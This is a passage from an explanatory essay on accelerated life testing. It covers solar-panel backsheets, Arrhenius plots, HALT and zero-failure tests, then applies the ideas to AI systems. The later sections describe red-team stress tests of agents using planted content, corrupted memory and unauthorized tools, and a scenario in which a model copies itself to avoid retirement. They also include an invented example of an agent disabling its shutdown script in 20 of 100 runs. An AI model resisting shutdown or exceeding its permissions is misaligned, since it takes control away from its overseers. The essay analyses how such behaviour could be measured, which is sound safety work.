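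An accelerated life test is a prediction in this sense, but engineers have an advantage over the policy makers. They can keep some units under use conditions, at 50 °C, from the day the test begins, although those units will take years to fail. Engineers can look for traces of the mechanism while the test is still running, but only if it leaves them before it causes failure.

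## How engineers check that the mechanism has not changed

In the 2010s many makers of solar panels adopted a cheaper kind of backsheet, the plastic film that insulates the electrical parts of a panel from behind. One polyamide film, known as AAA, went into about 12 gigawatts of panels. The usual accelerated tests did not make it crack, but outdoors it began to crack after as little as four years, and more than 90 per cent had failed within seven, according to Owen-Bellini, Moffitt and colleagues (2021), in *Towards validation of combined-accelerated stress testing through failure analysis of polyamide-based photovoltaic backsheets*. The film's manufacturer had gone bankrupt, and owners generally had to replace the whole panel because a cracked backsheet can cause electric shocks and arcing.

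*Advancing Reliability Assessments of Photovoltaic Modules and Materials Using Combined-Accelerated Stress Testing* explains that standard tests usually apply no more than two kinds of stress, together or in sequence. A panel on a roof is exposed to a combination of sunlight, heat, cold, damp and wind. Researchers therefore developed a *combined-accelerated stress test* (C-AST), which applies all of these in one chamber. They still had to show that the cracks it produced came from the same mechanism as cracks in panels outdoors.

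### Opening the failed parts

Engineers can compare mechanisms most directly by taking apart failed units from the test and from the field and looking for the same damage. Owen-Bellini and colleagues built small modules of four solar cells with AAA backsheets and exposed them to ultraviolet light, temperatures from −20 to 90 °C, changing humidity, water spray, mechanical load and voltage. One module cracked through after just over five months. They compared its backsheet with those of four panels that had stood outdoors in Rome, Bergamo, Changshu in China and Tonopah in Arizona.

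Infrared measurements showed the same chemical products of light damage on the outer surfaces of the test modules and all four field samples. The proportions differed, but moisture could explain why. Light produces compounds called imides, which moisture then turns into carboxylic acids, and more imides remained in the sample from dry Arizona.

The researchers also exposed one sample to 2,000 hours of heat in the dark and another to 1,500 hours of ultraviolet light at 45 °C. Neither sample deteriorated much, even though the second received more than four times as much ultraviolet light as the cracked module. The reaction with light apparently also needs heat, so an engineer can't simply multiply separate acceleration factors for light and heat.

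The cracks only partly matched those found in the field. In the test module, they started at the outer surface, over the metal ribbons that connect the cells. In the two field samples that had cracked through, from Rome and Bergamo, the cracks lay between the cells and seemed to start on the inner side, possibly because acetic acid from the plastic around the cells had attacked the film. Owen-Bellini and colleagues conclude that C-AST induces no unrealistic mechanisms, but this claim is stronger than their evidence, because none of their field samples had cracked over the ribbons.

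Sometimes the mechanism is unclear even when parts from the lab and the field look alike. pv magazine's *Putting polyvinylidene-fluoride backsheets to the test* (2022) reports on a group that compared stress-tested samples of another backsheet plastic with two panels that had spent about seven years in Arizona and western India. The plastic had become more crystalline, which probably contributes to cracking, but the group said it needed further work to confirm the mechanism. A failure can also destroy the evidence, as when a short circuit melts the filament that caused it.

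A new product has no units that have failed in the field for engineers to open. They can instead examine an older product of similar design, or units that have aged in service without failing, but they may have to rely mainly on the test data.

### Looking for a bend in the Arrhenius plot

A change of mechanism may show up as a bend in the Arrhenius line. Any two points lie on a straight line, so engineers must test at three or more temperatures to see a bend.

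The motor insulation that Maghsoodloo discusses was tested at four temperatures. Maghsoodloo fits a line with a slope of 0.65 eV and calls it an excellent model because it accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of life. But the slope between neighbouring temperatures falls from 0.79 eV (190 to 220 °C) to 0.55 eV (220 to 240 °C) and then 0.48 eV (240 to 260 °C). A standard lack-of-fit test gives a *p*-value of 0.056, so if the true relation were straight, chance alone would produce a departure at least this large in about one experiment in 18. Leaving out the suspect group at 260 °C doesn't resolve whether the relation is straight, because the other three groups show a bend of similar significance.

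The slope grows steeper as the temperature falls, as it would with several steps in sequence. Extending the slope between the two coolest groups to the design temperature of 180 °C gives a predicted life of about 13,600 hours, compared with 11,500 from the full line. The difference is modest only because the coolest test was close to the design temperature.

A straight plot does not rule out a change of mechanism. A masked mechanism leaves no bend, and even when two reactions both contribute to the damage, the bend can be too slight to notice. With the two parallel reactions described earlier, the product would last 3,030 hours at 100 °C, 833 at 120 °C and 224 at 140 °C. A straight line through the first and last points gives 770 hours at 120 °C, which is 8 per cent too low. If individual units vary as much as before, an engineer would need to test about 470 of them at each temperature to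 have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bend. Yet the same line predicts a life of 23 years at 50 °C, when the true life is 3.7 years.

Escobar and Meeker warn that test data have little power to reveal a faulty model. They add that the data typically contain no useful diagnostic information about stresses close to use conditions, where an error matters most.

### Comparing the spread of lifetimes

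The scale-accelerated model requires the same Weibull shape parameter or lognormal spread at every stress level. Parallel lines on a plot are a rough sign of this, and the formal check is the *likelihood-ratio test*, which NIST's *Likelihood ratio tests* sets out. The likelihood measures how probable a model makes the observed data. The analyst fits the data once with a separate spread at each stress level, which gives a maximum likelihood $L_1$, and once with a common spread, which gives a lower value $L_0$. The test statistic is

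$$\chi^2 = -2\ln\frac{L_0}{L_1}$$

If the assumption of a common spread is correct, this number approximately follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of parameters the assumption removes. A large value is evidence against the assumption.

For the motor insulation, fitting a separate lognormal distribution at each of the four temperatures takes eight parameters, a centre and a spread for each. Assuming a common spread reduces this to five, so the test has three degrees of freedom. The statistic is 14.2, well above the 5 per cent limit of 7.8. Without the 260 °C group, it drops to 0.55, against a limit of 6.0. This supports the suspicion about the hottest group's spread but doesn't show whether a new mechanism caused it. The same method can test the Arrhenius relation, which requires the four centres to lie on a straight line. Adding that requirement leaves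 three parameters, and the statistic for both assumptions together is 20.6, against a limit of 11.1.

With small samples, the likelihood ratio test often misses a change in the Weibull shape. ReliaWiki's *Likelihood Ratio Test Example*, from an online reference for reliability engineers, uses 17 failures at three temperatures between 133 and 153 °C. Fitted separately, the shapes are about 3.2, 2.6 and 3.6, and the test statistic is 0.48 against a limit of 6.0, so the data pass. But six failures determine a Weibull shape only to within a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. If the shape at one temperature had been half that at the others, a test of this size would usually have missed the difference.

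A common shape across stress levels doesn't prove that units fail by the same mechanism, even in a large sample, because two different mechanisms can have the same shape. Some practitioners conclude that it does. ReliaSoft's *Likelihood Ratio Test*, a help page for its analysis software, tells users that confirming a common shape confirms that units will fail in the same manner at different stress levels. A common shape at the test levels also doesn't show what happens at lower levels. In the invented product, mechanism A causes nearly all the test failures, so their spread is the same at every test temperature, but mechanism B destroys the product in use.

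A difference in shape does not prove that the mechanism has changed, either. In Accendo Reliability's *Common Slope Assumption*, a podcast for reliability engineers, the presenters argue that if the shapes differ, the extra stress has "almost certainly" created different mechanisms. Metal fatigue is a well-known exception. Lifetimes scatter more at low stress partly because a crack takes longer to start, and the delay depends on small flaws that vary from piece to piece. The metal still fails because a crack forms and grows. An unequal spread is a good reason to open the failed units, and what the engineer finds there should count for more than the statistic.

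### Setting a ceiling on the stress

Engineers can avoid some stress-induced mechanisms by setting a stress limit before the test. If they know that the adhesive in the bonded power element softens at 150 °C, they can keep the test at 120 °C. With an activation energy of 0.5 eV, the test then takes nearly three times as long as it would at 150 °C, but they don't have to decide afterwards which failures to discard.

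General rules for the maximum test temperature are unreliable. Maghsoodloo states that almost all metals change their properties above half their melting temperature and that a test must stay below this limit. For aluminium, half the melting temperature, measured from absolute zero, is about 193 °C. The simulated hot tests of aluminium conductors that sometimes overestimated life at milder temperatures were at 250 and 300 °C, well above the limit. But for ordinary tin–lead solder, which melts at 183 °C, the limit would be −45 °C. Solder is always used above that temperature, so the rule is useless for one of the most common materials in electronics. Engineers have to set the limit from what they know about the particular material. With lithium-ion batteries, they usually stay at or below 60 °C because the liquid electrolyte becomes unstable at higher temperatures.

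Hacke, Owen-Bellini and colleagues (2023), in *Acceleration Factors for Combined-Accelerated Stress Testing of Photovoltaic Modules*, describe how C-AST sets stress levels at the statistical tails of the natural environment, so that each condition is rare but possible outdoors. These levels give less acceleration than an extreme temperature would. They also don't guarantee realism, since a panel outdoors may never be exposed to all the rare conditions together, or as often as in the chamber.

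A ceiling on stress matters especially in a *step-stress* test, in which engineers start all units at a low stress and raise it at set times for the survivors. The model in *Robust inference for an interval-monitored step-stress experiment under proportional hazards* (Balakrishnan, Jaenada and Pardo, 2024) assumes that a unit's remaining life depends only on its total exposure so far, not on how that exposure accumulated. If the last step introduces a new failure mechanism, every surviving unit is exposed to it, and no group remains at the lower stress for comparison.

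Balakrishnan and colleagues also use an estimation method that is less sensitive to outliers than the usual one, which protects the estimate from contaminated data. But a few odd failures may be the only sign of a second mechanism, so engineers should examine those units before using a method that gives them less weight.

Limiting the maximum stress in a test cannot reveal a masked mechanism. In lithium-ion batteries, for example, metallic lithium builds up on an electrode mainly in the cold, so a test that only heats the batteries will miss it whatever maximum temperature engineers choose.

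### Keeping some units near use conditions

Engineers can test some units at or near the conditions for which they want a prediction. Escobar and Meeker describe an electronic product, Device-A, that had to meet a target failure rate through 10,000 and 30,000 hours at 10 °C. None of the 30 devices tested at 10 °C failed, while 10 of 100 failed at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C and 14 of 15 at 80 °C. Testing the most devices at 40 °C, where failures were fairly rare but did occur, made the engineers less dependent on results from the highest temperatures.

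The group at 10 °C is a direct but weak check on the prediction. If the lifetimes are lognormal with the same spread at every temperature, and all four groups ran for the same time, the failures at the three higher temperatures imply that fewer than one device in 1,000 would have failed at 10 °C by the end of the test. None of the 30 devices failed, which agrees with this. But even if the true figure were one in 100, at least ten times worse, there would be a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures. With 95 per cent confidence, the result rules out only a failure fraction above 9.5 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the engineers would have needed to test about 300 devices without a failure.

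Engineers can learn more from the same 30 devices by measuring deterioration instead of waiting for failures. If the devices' output drifts as they age, engineers can measure each one's rate of drift at 10 °C and compare it with the rate the Arrhenius line predicts. This works for gradual changes, such as a diode dimming, but much less well for a crack that starts late and spreads quickly.

### Varying the assumptions

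When the data can't decide between two assumptions, engineers can at least find out how much the choice matters. In a *sensitivity analysis* they change an assumption, repeat the calculation and see how far the answer moves. Escobar and Meeker apply this to the spring tests. They replace the compression *X* in the formula for the logarithm of life with

$$W = \begin{cases} \dfrac{X^{\lambda}-1}{\lambda} & \lambda \neq 0 \\[2ex] \ln X & \lambda = 0 \end{cases}$$

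and vary λ from −1 to 2. The values λ = 0 and λ = 1 give the two formulas already compared, with estimates of 900 and 84 megacycles (million cycles) for the age by which a tenth of the springs have failed.

The target was 500 megacycles, so the estimate meets it under one assumption and falls far short under the other. Escobar and Meeker remark that the springs would not meet the target even under the more optimistic assumption, presumably because the margin of error around 900 extends below 500. The engineers were almost certain that the true value of λ was below 1, so they could safely design the springs as if it were 1.

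This kind of analysis covers only the alternatives the analyst thinks to include. Every value of λ describes a smooth relation between compression and life, so varying λ does not account for a second mechanism that takes over at gentle compression.

The same reasoning helps to explain R. A. Evans's view that acceleration factors much larger than 10 are rarely credible. If an engineer overestimates the activation energy by a fraction *f* of its true value, the predicted life is too long by a factor of $AF^{f}$, where *AF* is the true acceleration factor. An overestimate of 20 per cent makes the prediction 1.6 times too long when the true factor is 10, and 4 times too long when it is 1,000. The error grows with the true factor, and 10 is not a physical threshold. Evans had also argued in 1977 that needing a quick answer does not justify an accelerated test, even when the test is "the only game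 in town".

Larger acceleration factors are easier to defend where the physics is well understood. Maghsoodloo gives the example of a bond between two different metals, which weakens as atoms diffuse and leave voids. The bonds lasted 190 hours on average at 100 °C. With an activation energy of 0.90 eV, the factor for use at 25 °C is 1,142, which gives a life of about 25 years. Reported activation energies for this kind of diffusion run from 0.9 to 1.1 eV, and the upper value would give a factor of about 5,500, so 0.90 is the cautious choice. An engineer who has confirmed the voids under a microscope has much better grounds for such a factor than one who has only fitted a line to the data. But knowing how atoms diffuse doesn't show that the bond's casing will last 25 years, and something else may well fail first.

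### Comparing predictions with field records

Standard tests for solar panels usually address one failure mechanism each, and Hacke and colleagues note that a test tends to appear only after its mechanism has caused extensive trouble in the field. C-AST is meant to find failures nobody has anticipated, but with AAA it reproduced one that engineers already knew about, which is easier than predicting it.

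Owen-Bellini and colleagues' sample from Changshu had tiny surface cracks but none that went through the film. They expected that with more time outdoors it would probably have cracked over the ribbons, as the test module did. Evidence from another site partly supports this by showing that such cracks occur in ordinary use. A presentation on NIST's website describes an installation that included 6 megawatts of panels with polyamide backsheets. All of those backsheets had cracked along the ribbons, some had burned through, and the owners replaced every panel on the site.

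This agreement concerns where the film cracks, not how long it lasts. To confirm a life prediction, engineers would have to state the expected lifetime before the product goes on sale, then record when and why units fail in service. A product that lasts as long as predicted has few failures in its early years, so confirmation may come after the manufacturer has stopped making it. Lifetimes also vary more in the field than in the laboratory, because customers live in different climates and use the product at different rates. Engineers must allow for that variation before attributing a discrepancy to the acceleration model.

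## Highly accelerated tests that look for weaknesses

Engineers can avoid many of these difficulties if they only need to know what will break, not when. In a highly accelerated life test (HALT), they increase the stress on a few early units until something fails, find out why, and change the design before production starts. Gregg Hobbs, a consulting engineer, named the method in 1988, though the name is misleading because the test doesn't measure lifetime. Hobbs (2008), in *HALT and HASS The Accepted Quality and Reliability Paradigm*, contrasts HALT, in which engineers hope the product fails, with a compliance test, in which they run it through specified conditions and hope it passes.

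### Breaking a product step by step

Engineers fix the units to a vibration table inside a temperature chamber, keep them running and monitor them for faults. They raise and lower the temperature in steps, increase the vibration, switch rapidly between hot and cold, and then apply temperature and vibration together. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), testers usually leave out humidity because its effects take too long to appear. The steps go far beyond the product's specification. Electronic Design's *Optimize HALT Results With Best Practices* recommends testing from −40 to 140 °C, even for a product meant to work only between 0 and 40 °C.

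When a unit stops working, the engineers return the stress to normal. The stress at which it stopped is an *operating limit* if the unit recovers and a *destruct limit* if it still doesn't work. They patch or replace the failed part and keep raising the stress, since another weakness may appear at a slightly higher level. Accendo Reliability cites a summary of results from one test centre, in which about 20 per cent of the distinct failures occurred only under combined stresses, so a team that applied heat and vibration separately would have missed them.

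The engineers then look for the root cause. Suppose the wire lead of a component has snapped. They find a nick in the metal, trace it to a badly shaped forming tool, replace the tool, and repeat the conditions that broke the lead. Hobbs treats this repeat as a separate step, and one of his cases shows why a fix needs checking. Designers who blamed heat for a product's failures added cooling fans. The fans clogged with lint and vibrated, the vibration caused more failures, and the designers added more fans. Hobbs recommended going back to one fan and cleaning it occasionally, which worked.

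The team then looks for the next weakness. According to Hobbs Engineering's *What is HALT?*, the process should continue until no identifiable weakness could cause failures in the field, or until those that remain would cost too much to fix.

HALT does not predict how long a product will last. In a test meant for prediction, engineers generally know the failure modes beforehand and have a model relating the mechanism to the stress, as Escobar and Meeker explain. In HALT they may have neither. They also change the product in response to each failure, so the results describe a design that the company no longer plans to sell. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list predicting life from a HALT as a pitfall of accelerated testing. An AI developer can likewise use a stress test to find faults to repair without claiming to know how often they would occur in ordinary use.

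### The dispute over failures far beyond use conditions

If a unit breaks at four times the vibration it will ever meet, should anyone care? Hobbs thinks that they usually should, and his main argument comes from metal fatigue. He gives the damage *D* from *n* cycles of mechanical stress σ as roughly

$$D \approx n\,\sigma^{\beta}$$

where the exponent β is between 8 and 12 for most materials under many small cycles. With an exponent of 10, doubling the stress does about 1,000 times as much damage per cycle. Ten minutes of shaking at twice the normal stress then does as much damage as a week at the normal level. A quick failure on the vibration table may be the same crack that would have grown slowly in service.

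Hobbs also argues that the stress that exposes a weakness in the laboratory may differ from the one that exposes it in use. In Electronic Design's *Reflections on HALT and HASS* (2005), he calls this the *crossover effect*. A vibration table applies hundreds or thousands of stress cycles a second, while a chamber completes only a few temperature cycles an hour. A weak joint that would break after years of daily heating and cooling may therefore break after minutes of vibration. Hobbs concludes that engineers should judge a failure by its mode and mechanism, and that the type and level of the stress are "totally unimportant".

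Hobbs, in *Pitfalls to Avoid in HALT and HASS*, goes further and writes that anything that shows up in HALT will usually show up in the field eventually. But he adds that a test above solder's melting point will produce irrelevant failures, and that engineers need not fix everything they find.

His best evidence comes from a product he put through HALT, using four units over a few weeks. Twelve other units then ran day and night for 16 weeks under normal conditions. HALT had already exposed 97 per cent of the problems that appeared in the longer test. It missed only one, because a technician had been regreasing a screw every evening without telling him.

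This impressive result shows that HALT found nearly all the problems that occurred under normal conditions. But the dispute is about what fraction of HALT failures would also have occurred under those conditions. The result does not establish that fraction, and Hobbs gives no count of the HALT failures that never occurred in normal use. He also sold HALT training and equipment, and says that most companies that use the method successfully do not publish their results.

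Critics cite a case that the statistician Wayne Nelson described in 1990, in which a manufacturer paid heavily to remove a failure that only the test's high stress had caused. The National Research Council describes highly accelerated life testing (HALT) as a way to induce failures that are unlikely under normal operating conditions. But Nelson's case shows only that money can be wasted this way, and the Council gives no figures on how often that happens.

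Better evidence is hard to collect because once engineers fix a weakness found by HALT, nobody can observe whether it would have caused failures in the field. Hobbs could make his comparison only because the designers refused to believe the HALT results and left the product unchanged until the longer test was over.

The fatigue formula also cannot determine whether a fault matters, because its result depends heavily on the exponent. In another of Hobbs's cases, ten minutes of vibration at four times the specified level exposed a fault in aircraft equipment. That is equivalent to 15 months of continuous vibration at the specified level if the exponent is 8, and to more than 300 years if it is 12. Hobbs knew that the fault mattered because the equipment had already been failing in service.

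### What root-cause analysis can settle

An engineer who opens the failed unit can often tell whether the same mechanism could act in ordinary use. An adhesive that softens only at 150 °C won't fail that way in a product that stays at 50 °C. But a crack that starts at a nick in a wire can also grow under ordinary vibration, though more slowly.

The engineer also has to consider how much units vary. GlobalSpec's *The 10 key elements of successful highly accelerated life testing* suggests asking whether some units could fail in the same way at lower stress levels. Suppose a connector breaks at an average shock of 40 g, and the hardest knock in use is 20 g. If breaking strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 g, practically no connectors will break in use, but with a standard deviation of 8 g, about 6 in 1,000 will. The average margin is 20 g in both cases, and a test of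 four units estimates the standard deviation poorly.

Predicting how often a relevant failure will happen in service is much harder. Hobbs admits that the answer may require computer modelling and depends heavily on the history of stress in use, so he prefers to fix weaknesses without much analysis, which is often sensible. In *Role of Accelerated Testing in Attaining High Reliability in Small Production Quantity*, Loescher (2011) describes a field test at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, in which a signal cable was slightly longer than the recommended maximum of 1,200 metres. The team could have measured how reliability fell with length, but adding a repeater to boost the signal halfway along the cable was cheaper and more certain.

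The two sides therefore disagree partly about which mistake costs more. Hobbs reports that at Hewlett-Packard in the 1990s, a weakness that engineers failed to fix after a similar test typically led to $10 million in field failures. A $50,000 fix is worth making if the chance of such a loss is more than 0.5 per cent, and a $5 million fix if the chance is more than 50 per cent. Root-cause analysis matters most for expensive fixes like the one in Nelson's case. Hobbs's rule works well for cheap fixes that do no harm, even if many of the failures are irrelevant.

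### When nothing fails

Some engineers have also used high-stress tests to try to prove that a product is reliable. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (Thomas, 2015), a Sandia report, describes the extreme form. Engineers expose a minimal number of units, often from a pre-production lot, to a single stress far above normal. If none fail, some might claim to have demonstrated a certain level of reliability in normal use. Thomas points out that this claim depends on an assumed relation between the stress and the probability of failure.

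A simple calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose 10 units run for 1,000 hours at high stress and all survive. If the failure rate λ is constant, the chance that *n* units all survive for a time *T* is $e^{-n\lambda T}$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. Chen (2023), in *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test*, gives the general formula, in which α is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence:

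$$\lambda_{max} = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{nT} = \frac{3.00}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 0.00030 \text{ per hour}$$

The mean life is 1/λ, so it is at least about 3,300 hours at the test stress. The mean life in ordinary use depends on the acceleration factor.

| Assumed acceleration factor | Lower bound on mean life in use | Units that would survive five years at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 167,000 hours (19 years) | 77% |
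| 5 | 16,700 hours (1.9 years) | 7% |
| 1 | 3,300 hours (4.6 months) | almost none |

The test result is the same in every row. With no failures to compare across stress levels, the factor has to come from earlier experience or a handbook.

Even if the factor of 50 is right for one mechanism, the bound of 19 years does not apply to others. For a mechanism that the stress does not speed up, the test is equivalent to 1,000 hours of ordinary use per unit, and the bound is less than five months. The test gives no bound for a mechanism that needs something missing from the test, such as moisture in a dry oven.

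Loescher describes a test at Sandia of seven circuit cards for a system in a remote location. The cards ran at 65 °C for 1,184 hours without a failure. Assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the engineers estimated with 90 per cent confidence that a card had at least a 94 per cent chance of surviving a year at 20 °C. The formula above gives the same result, with an acceleration factor of 40. With the same data but an activation energy of 0.4 eV, which is still within the range that NIST calls typical, the factor is only 8 and the estimate drops to 74 per cent.

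The constant failure rate is also a strong assumption. It makes testing 10 units for 1,000 hours equivalent to testing 1,000 units for 10 hours, although the shorter test could not reveal that a part wears out after 500 hours. Engineers who expect wear-out can use a Weibull distribution instead, but they must then assume its shape parameter. Electronics Cooling (2025) describes a standard test that requires 32 components to survive 100 cycles. With a shape parameter of 3, an engineer could in theory test only 3 components for a little over twice as long. But if the true shape parameter is 2, those 3 components provide only as much evidence as about 15 in the standard test. The longer test may also start a failure mechanism that the shorter one would not.

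### What a failure and a clean pass each license

A single failure shows that a unit has a weakness that a particular stress can expose. That is reason to open the unit, and to change the design if the mechanism could act in ordinary use or if the fix is cheap and harmless. Failures in these tests can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, however many units break.

If all 10 units survive and are a random sample of the units that customers will get, the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 74 per cent of such units would survive 1,000 hours at the test stress. This calculation does not assume a constant failure rate or use an acceleration factor. Any claim about years of ordinary service requires a justified acceleration factor for every failure mechanism that matters in that service.

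Even the narrow claim covers only faults that the test could reveal. Electronic Design's *Wrong Method* describes a stack of pneumatic valves that failed under vibration only when the air was between −20 and −30 °C. They worked well at higher and lower temperatures, so a colder test would have missed the fault. Hobbs has seen mounting fixtures that kept the vibration from reaching the product, and lightning protection that drained off a high test voltage before it reached the circuits. In one of his experiments, 13 samples with cracked solder joints all showed intermittent faults, but each did so at only one combination of temperature and vibration, which was different for every sample.

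Hobbs advises companies that want to try HALT to start with a product they know has problems, because a mature product should show no weaknesses and the company might wrongly conclude that the method does not work. If the test has already exposed a known weakness in one unit, a later pass by a similar unit is also better evidence that the new unit does not have that weakness.

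## What stress, exposure and mechanism mean for an AI system

A program usually fails because an input has reached a fault that was there from the first day, not because a material has softened or corroded. This does not rule out life testing for software, including AI models. Engineers have long predicted how often programs will fail in use, and one group ran a full accelerated life test on a program and then checked the resulting prediction.

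### Life tests on ordinary software

One established method keeps stress at the level of normal use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, has engineers begin with an *operational profile*, a numerical description of how people will use the system. Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone service in which answered voice calls to people without pagers make up 18 per cent of operations, unanswered ones 17 per cent and faxes 15 per cent. If testers run operations in these proportions, a fault that affects only faxes should cause failures about as often per operation as it would in service. Williams (2014), in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, recommends profiles for this reason. *Experiences with Software Reliability Measurement* (1989) gives failures per thousand hours of program execution as a common measure, which excludes idle time.

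This works like the washing machine test, with operations in place of loads. It meets the same-mechanism condition if the profile is accurate and running the operations close together does not change how they fail.

Some programs also deteriorate as they run. A program with a *memory leak* keeps memory it no longer needs until the computer runs short. *Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure* (Matias, Trivedi and Maciel, 2010) describes tests on a version of the Apache web server that had such a leak, and *Accelerated Life Testing (ALT) Applied to Software Systems* (Trivedi, 2021) gives the details. Larger web pages made the leak worse, so the engineers used page size as the accelerating variable. They measured exposure in requests and counted the server process as failed when it grew past 100 megabytes, because 30 processes of that size would fill the memory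 of a typical server.

They ran seven tests at each of three page sizes. The Weibull shape parameters were similar (24.1, 25.0 and 22.1), and doubling the page size cut life to about a quarter. From these results they predicted a mean life of about 36,500 requests at the ordinary page size of 200 kilobytes. When they ran the server at that size, they observed 34,400, so the prediction was 6 per cent too high. The accelerated tests needed a seventh as many requests as the same number of ordinary tests.

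The prediction was accurate partly because the engineers had found the leak before they designed the test. The acceleration factor was also modest, about 15 at the largest page size. Only the size of the process counted as failure, so a crash from an unrelated bug could not affect the result.

In *Software Rejuvenation Scheduling Using Accelerated Life Testing* (2014), Zhao, Jin and colleagues added memory leaks to an online bookstore program and assumed that no other kind of ageing mattered. Their test programs lost between 47 and 150 kilobytes of memory a second, compared with a normal rate of 0.0124. Leaking a gigabyte takes about two and a half years at the normal rate and less than two hours at the fastest test rate. Any fault that needs weeks of running to develop would be a masked mechanism in such a test. Zhao and colleagues also note that software engineering has no standard accelerating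 stresses, so each team has to find its own.

### Matching the terms

Software can therefore have a life test, but a life test for AI needs a counterpart for each term. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) match established reliability engineering methods to AI and list what engineers must reinterpret. The table draws partly on their list.

| Life test | AI counterpart | Where the match is loose |
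|---|---|---|
| Unit on test | One run of the system on one task | Many runs of one model are not many separate products |
| Hours or cycles | Queries, task-hours, tool calls or miles | The choice of measure can change the prediction |
| Failure | An event defined in writing, such as an action outside the agent's permissions | Permissions are often vague |
| Use conditions | The distribution of real tasks, users and tools | It shifts as people find new uses |
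| Accelerating variable | More runs, harder or hostile inputs, faults in the surroundings | Pressure has no natural unit |
| Failure mechanism | The process that leads to the failure | It can be described at several levels |
| Acceleration factor | Exposure per failure in use divided by exposure per failure under test, for one mechanism | No established law supplies it |
| Activation energy | None known | |

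If an agent fails through some mechanism once in 10,000 ordinary tasks and once in 50 test tasks, the acceleration factor is 200. Calculating the factor this way requires both rates, but the purpose of the test is to estimate the failure rate on ordinary tasks from the rate on test tasks.

A count of failures means little without exposure. Pan and colleagues analyse records of self-driving cars on public roads in California, where a *disengagement* is any exit from autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Zoox had about seven times as many per thousand miles (0.593 against 0.083). The definition of failure also matters, because a disengagement is not a crash and the count misses dangerous driving if nobody takes over.

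For an agent that uses software tools, the right measure of exposure depends on the failure mechanism. Suppose an agent fails in 1 per cent of tasks that take 20 tool calls. If every call carries the same small risk, the agent will fail in nearly 10 per cent of tasks that take 200 calls. If it fails by misreading the instruction at the start, the figure may stay at 1 per cent. A tester can't know which figure to expect without knowing why the agent fails.

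Use conditions are hard to reproduce because a short description of a situation differs from the situation itself. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests that describe a scenario to a language model and ask what it would do. In their example, a questionnaire tells the model that its developer will retire it tomorrow and asks whether it will copy itself to escape. An agent working in the company would instead receive lunch plans, emails and file listings, with its replacement mentioned in only one message. It would have to notice the news, work out what it meant and think of copying itself without being given that option. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that whether answers predict actions is still an open question. But the two situations clearly involve different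 steps, which is reason enough not to assume that the mechanism is the same.

### Three ways to accelerate an AI test

*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to make an AI system fail sooner. *Use-rate acceleration* runs it more often, for example by driving an autonomous car 200 miles a day instead of 20. *Input-data acceleration* gives it harder inputs, such as noisy images, deliberate attacks, or identical twins for a face-recognition system. *Environment acceleration* puts it in surroundings its training data did not cover.

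Pan and colleagues extend these to agents. Their testers would plant misleading content for the agent to find, corrupt its stored memory, offer it tools it has no permission to use, or crash parts of the system. Their stated aim is to see how performance deteriorates and whether the safeguards detect, contain and repair the damage. This is closer to HALT than to a test that predicts a failure rate.

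Neither paper states the same-mechanism condition. Hong and colleagues say that higher mileage makes failures easier to observe if "all other conditions" are comparable, but they don't extend this requirement to harder inputs or new environments. They call modelling the acceleration factor the key step, but don't ask whether the failures under stress would occur in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues come closer in their conclusion, where they write that many recent agent studies use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers built in, and that field observations must confirm the mechanisms before anyone uses them to estimate failure rates. This advice is sound, but they don't specify what would count as the same mechanism.

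The omission matters in the laboratory test that Pan and colleagues present as an example of accelerated life testing. Faddi and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and attacked it by altering the images slightly. They varied the type and strength of the attack and counted misclassifications while retraining the classifier. Accuracy fell and then recovered. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the analysis tracks how failures accumulate under attack but does not convert them into a failure rate for ordinary photographs.

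Such a conversion would be risky. Consider a simple classifier that multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in an image by +1 or −1 and adds up the results. If camera noise changes every number by a tiny amount ε in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by about 55ε. An attacker who matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight moves the total by 3,072ε. Real classifiers are more complicated, but Hong and colleagues cite research that attributes their weakness to similar, nearly linear behaviour. Both noise and attacks can produce the same failure mode, a wrong label, but an attack does so by making thousands of small changes add up instead of mostly cancelling. The attack test is therefore a reasonable guide to use conditions that include such attackers, but a poor guide to the effects of a dirty lens.

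Hong and colleagues also report a comparison by Fremont and colleagues, who took autonomous-driving scenarios from simulation to a test track. On the track, 62.5 per cent of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation led to unsafe behaviour, and 93.3 per cent of the safe ones stayed safe. Where the car failed both times, the comparison does not establish that it failed for the same reason.

### Three levels of mechanism

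An engineer can describe the failure of a damp circuit board in terms of moisture, dissolved metal and a growing filament. The corresponding description for an AI agent is less clear. In an invented example, an agent is working through a list of tasks when a notice appears that the computer will shut down before the agent can finish. In 20 of 100 test runs, the agent finds the shutdown script, disables it and goes on working.

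At the level of *behaviour*, the mechanism is that the agent removes a control that stands in its way. At the level of *reasons*, there are at least four possibilities. The agent may have misread its instructions and thought it had permission. It may have understood the shutdown but put finishing the task first. It may have been playing a role, because the scene resembled stories in which a machine resists being switched off. Or it may have had a goal of its own, such as staying in operation. At the level of *computation*, the mechanism is whatever the network computed between the notice and the command.

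Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young treat a system as having a goal if attributing that goal helps predict how it tends to behave. On this view, each of the four reasons is a hypothesis about the circumstances in which the agent would do something similar. Attributing these reasons to the agent need not imply that it has feelings or a conscious plan.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often the agent will disable a control without permission in a million ordinary work sessions. The frequencies in the table are invented, and the calculation rests on the generous assumption that the 20 per cent rate holds in every session where the reason could apply.

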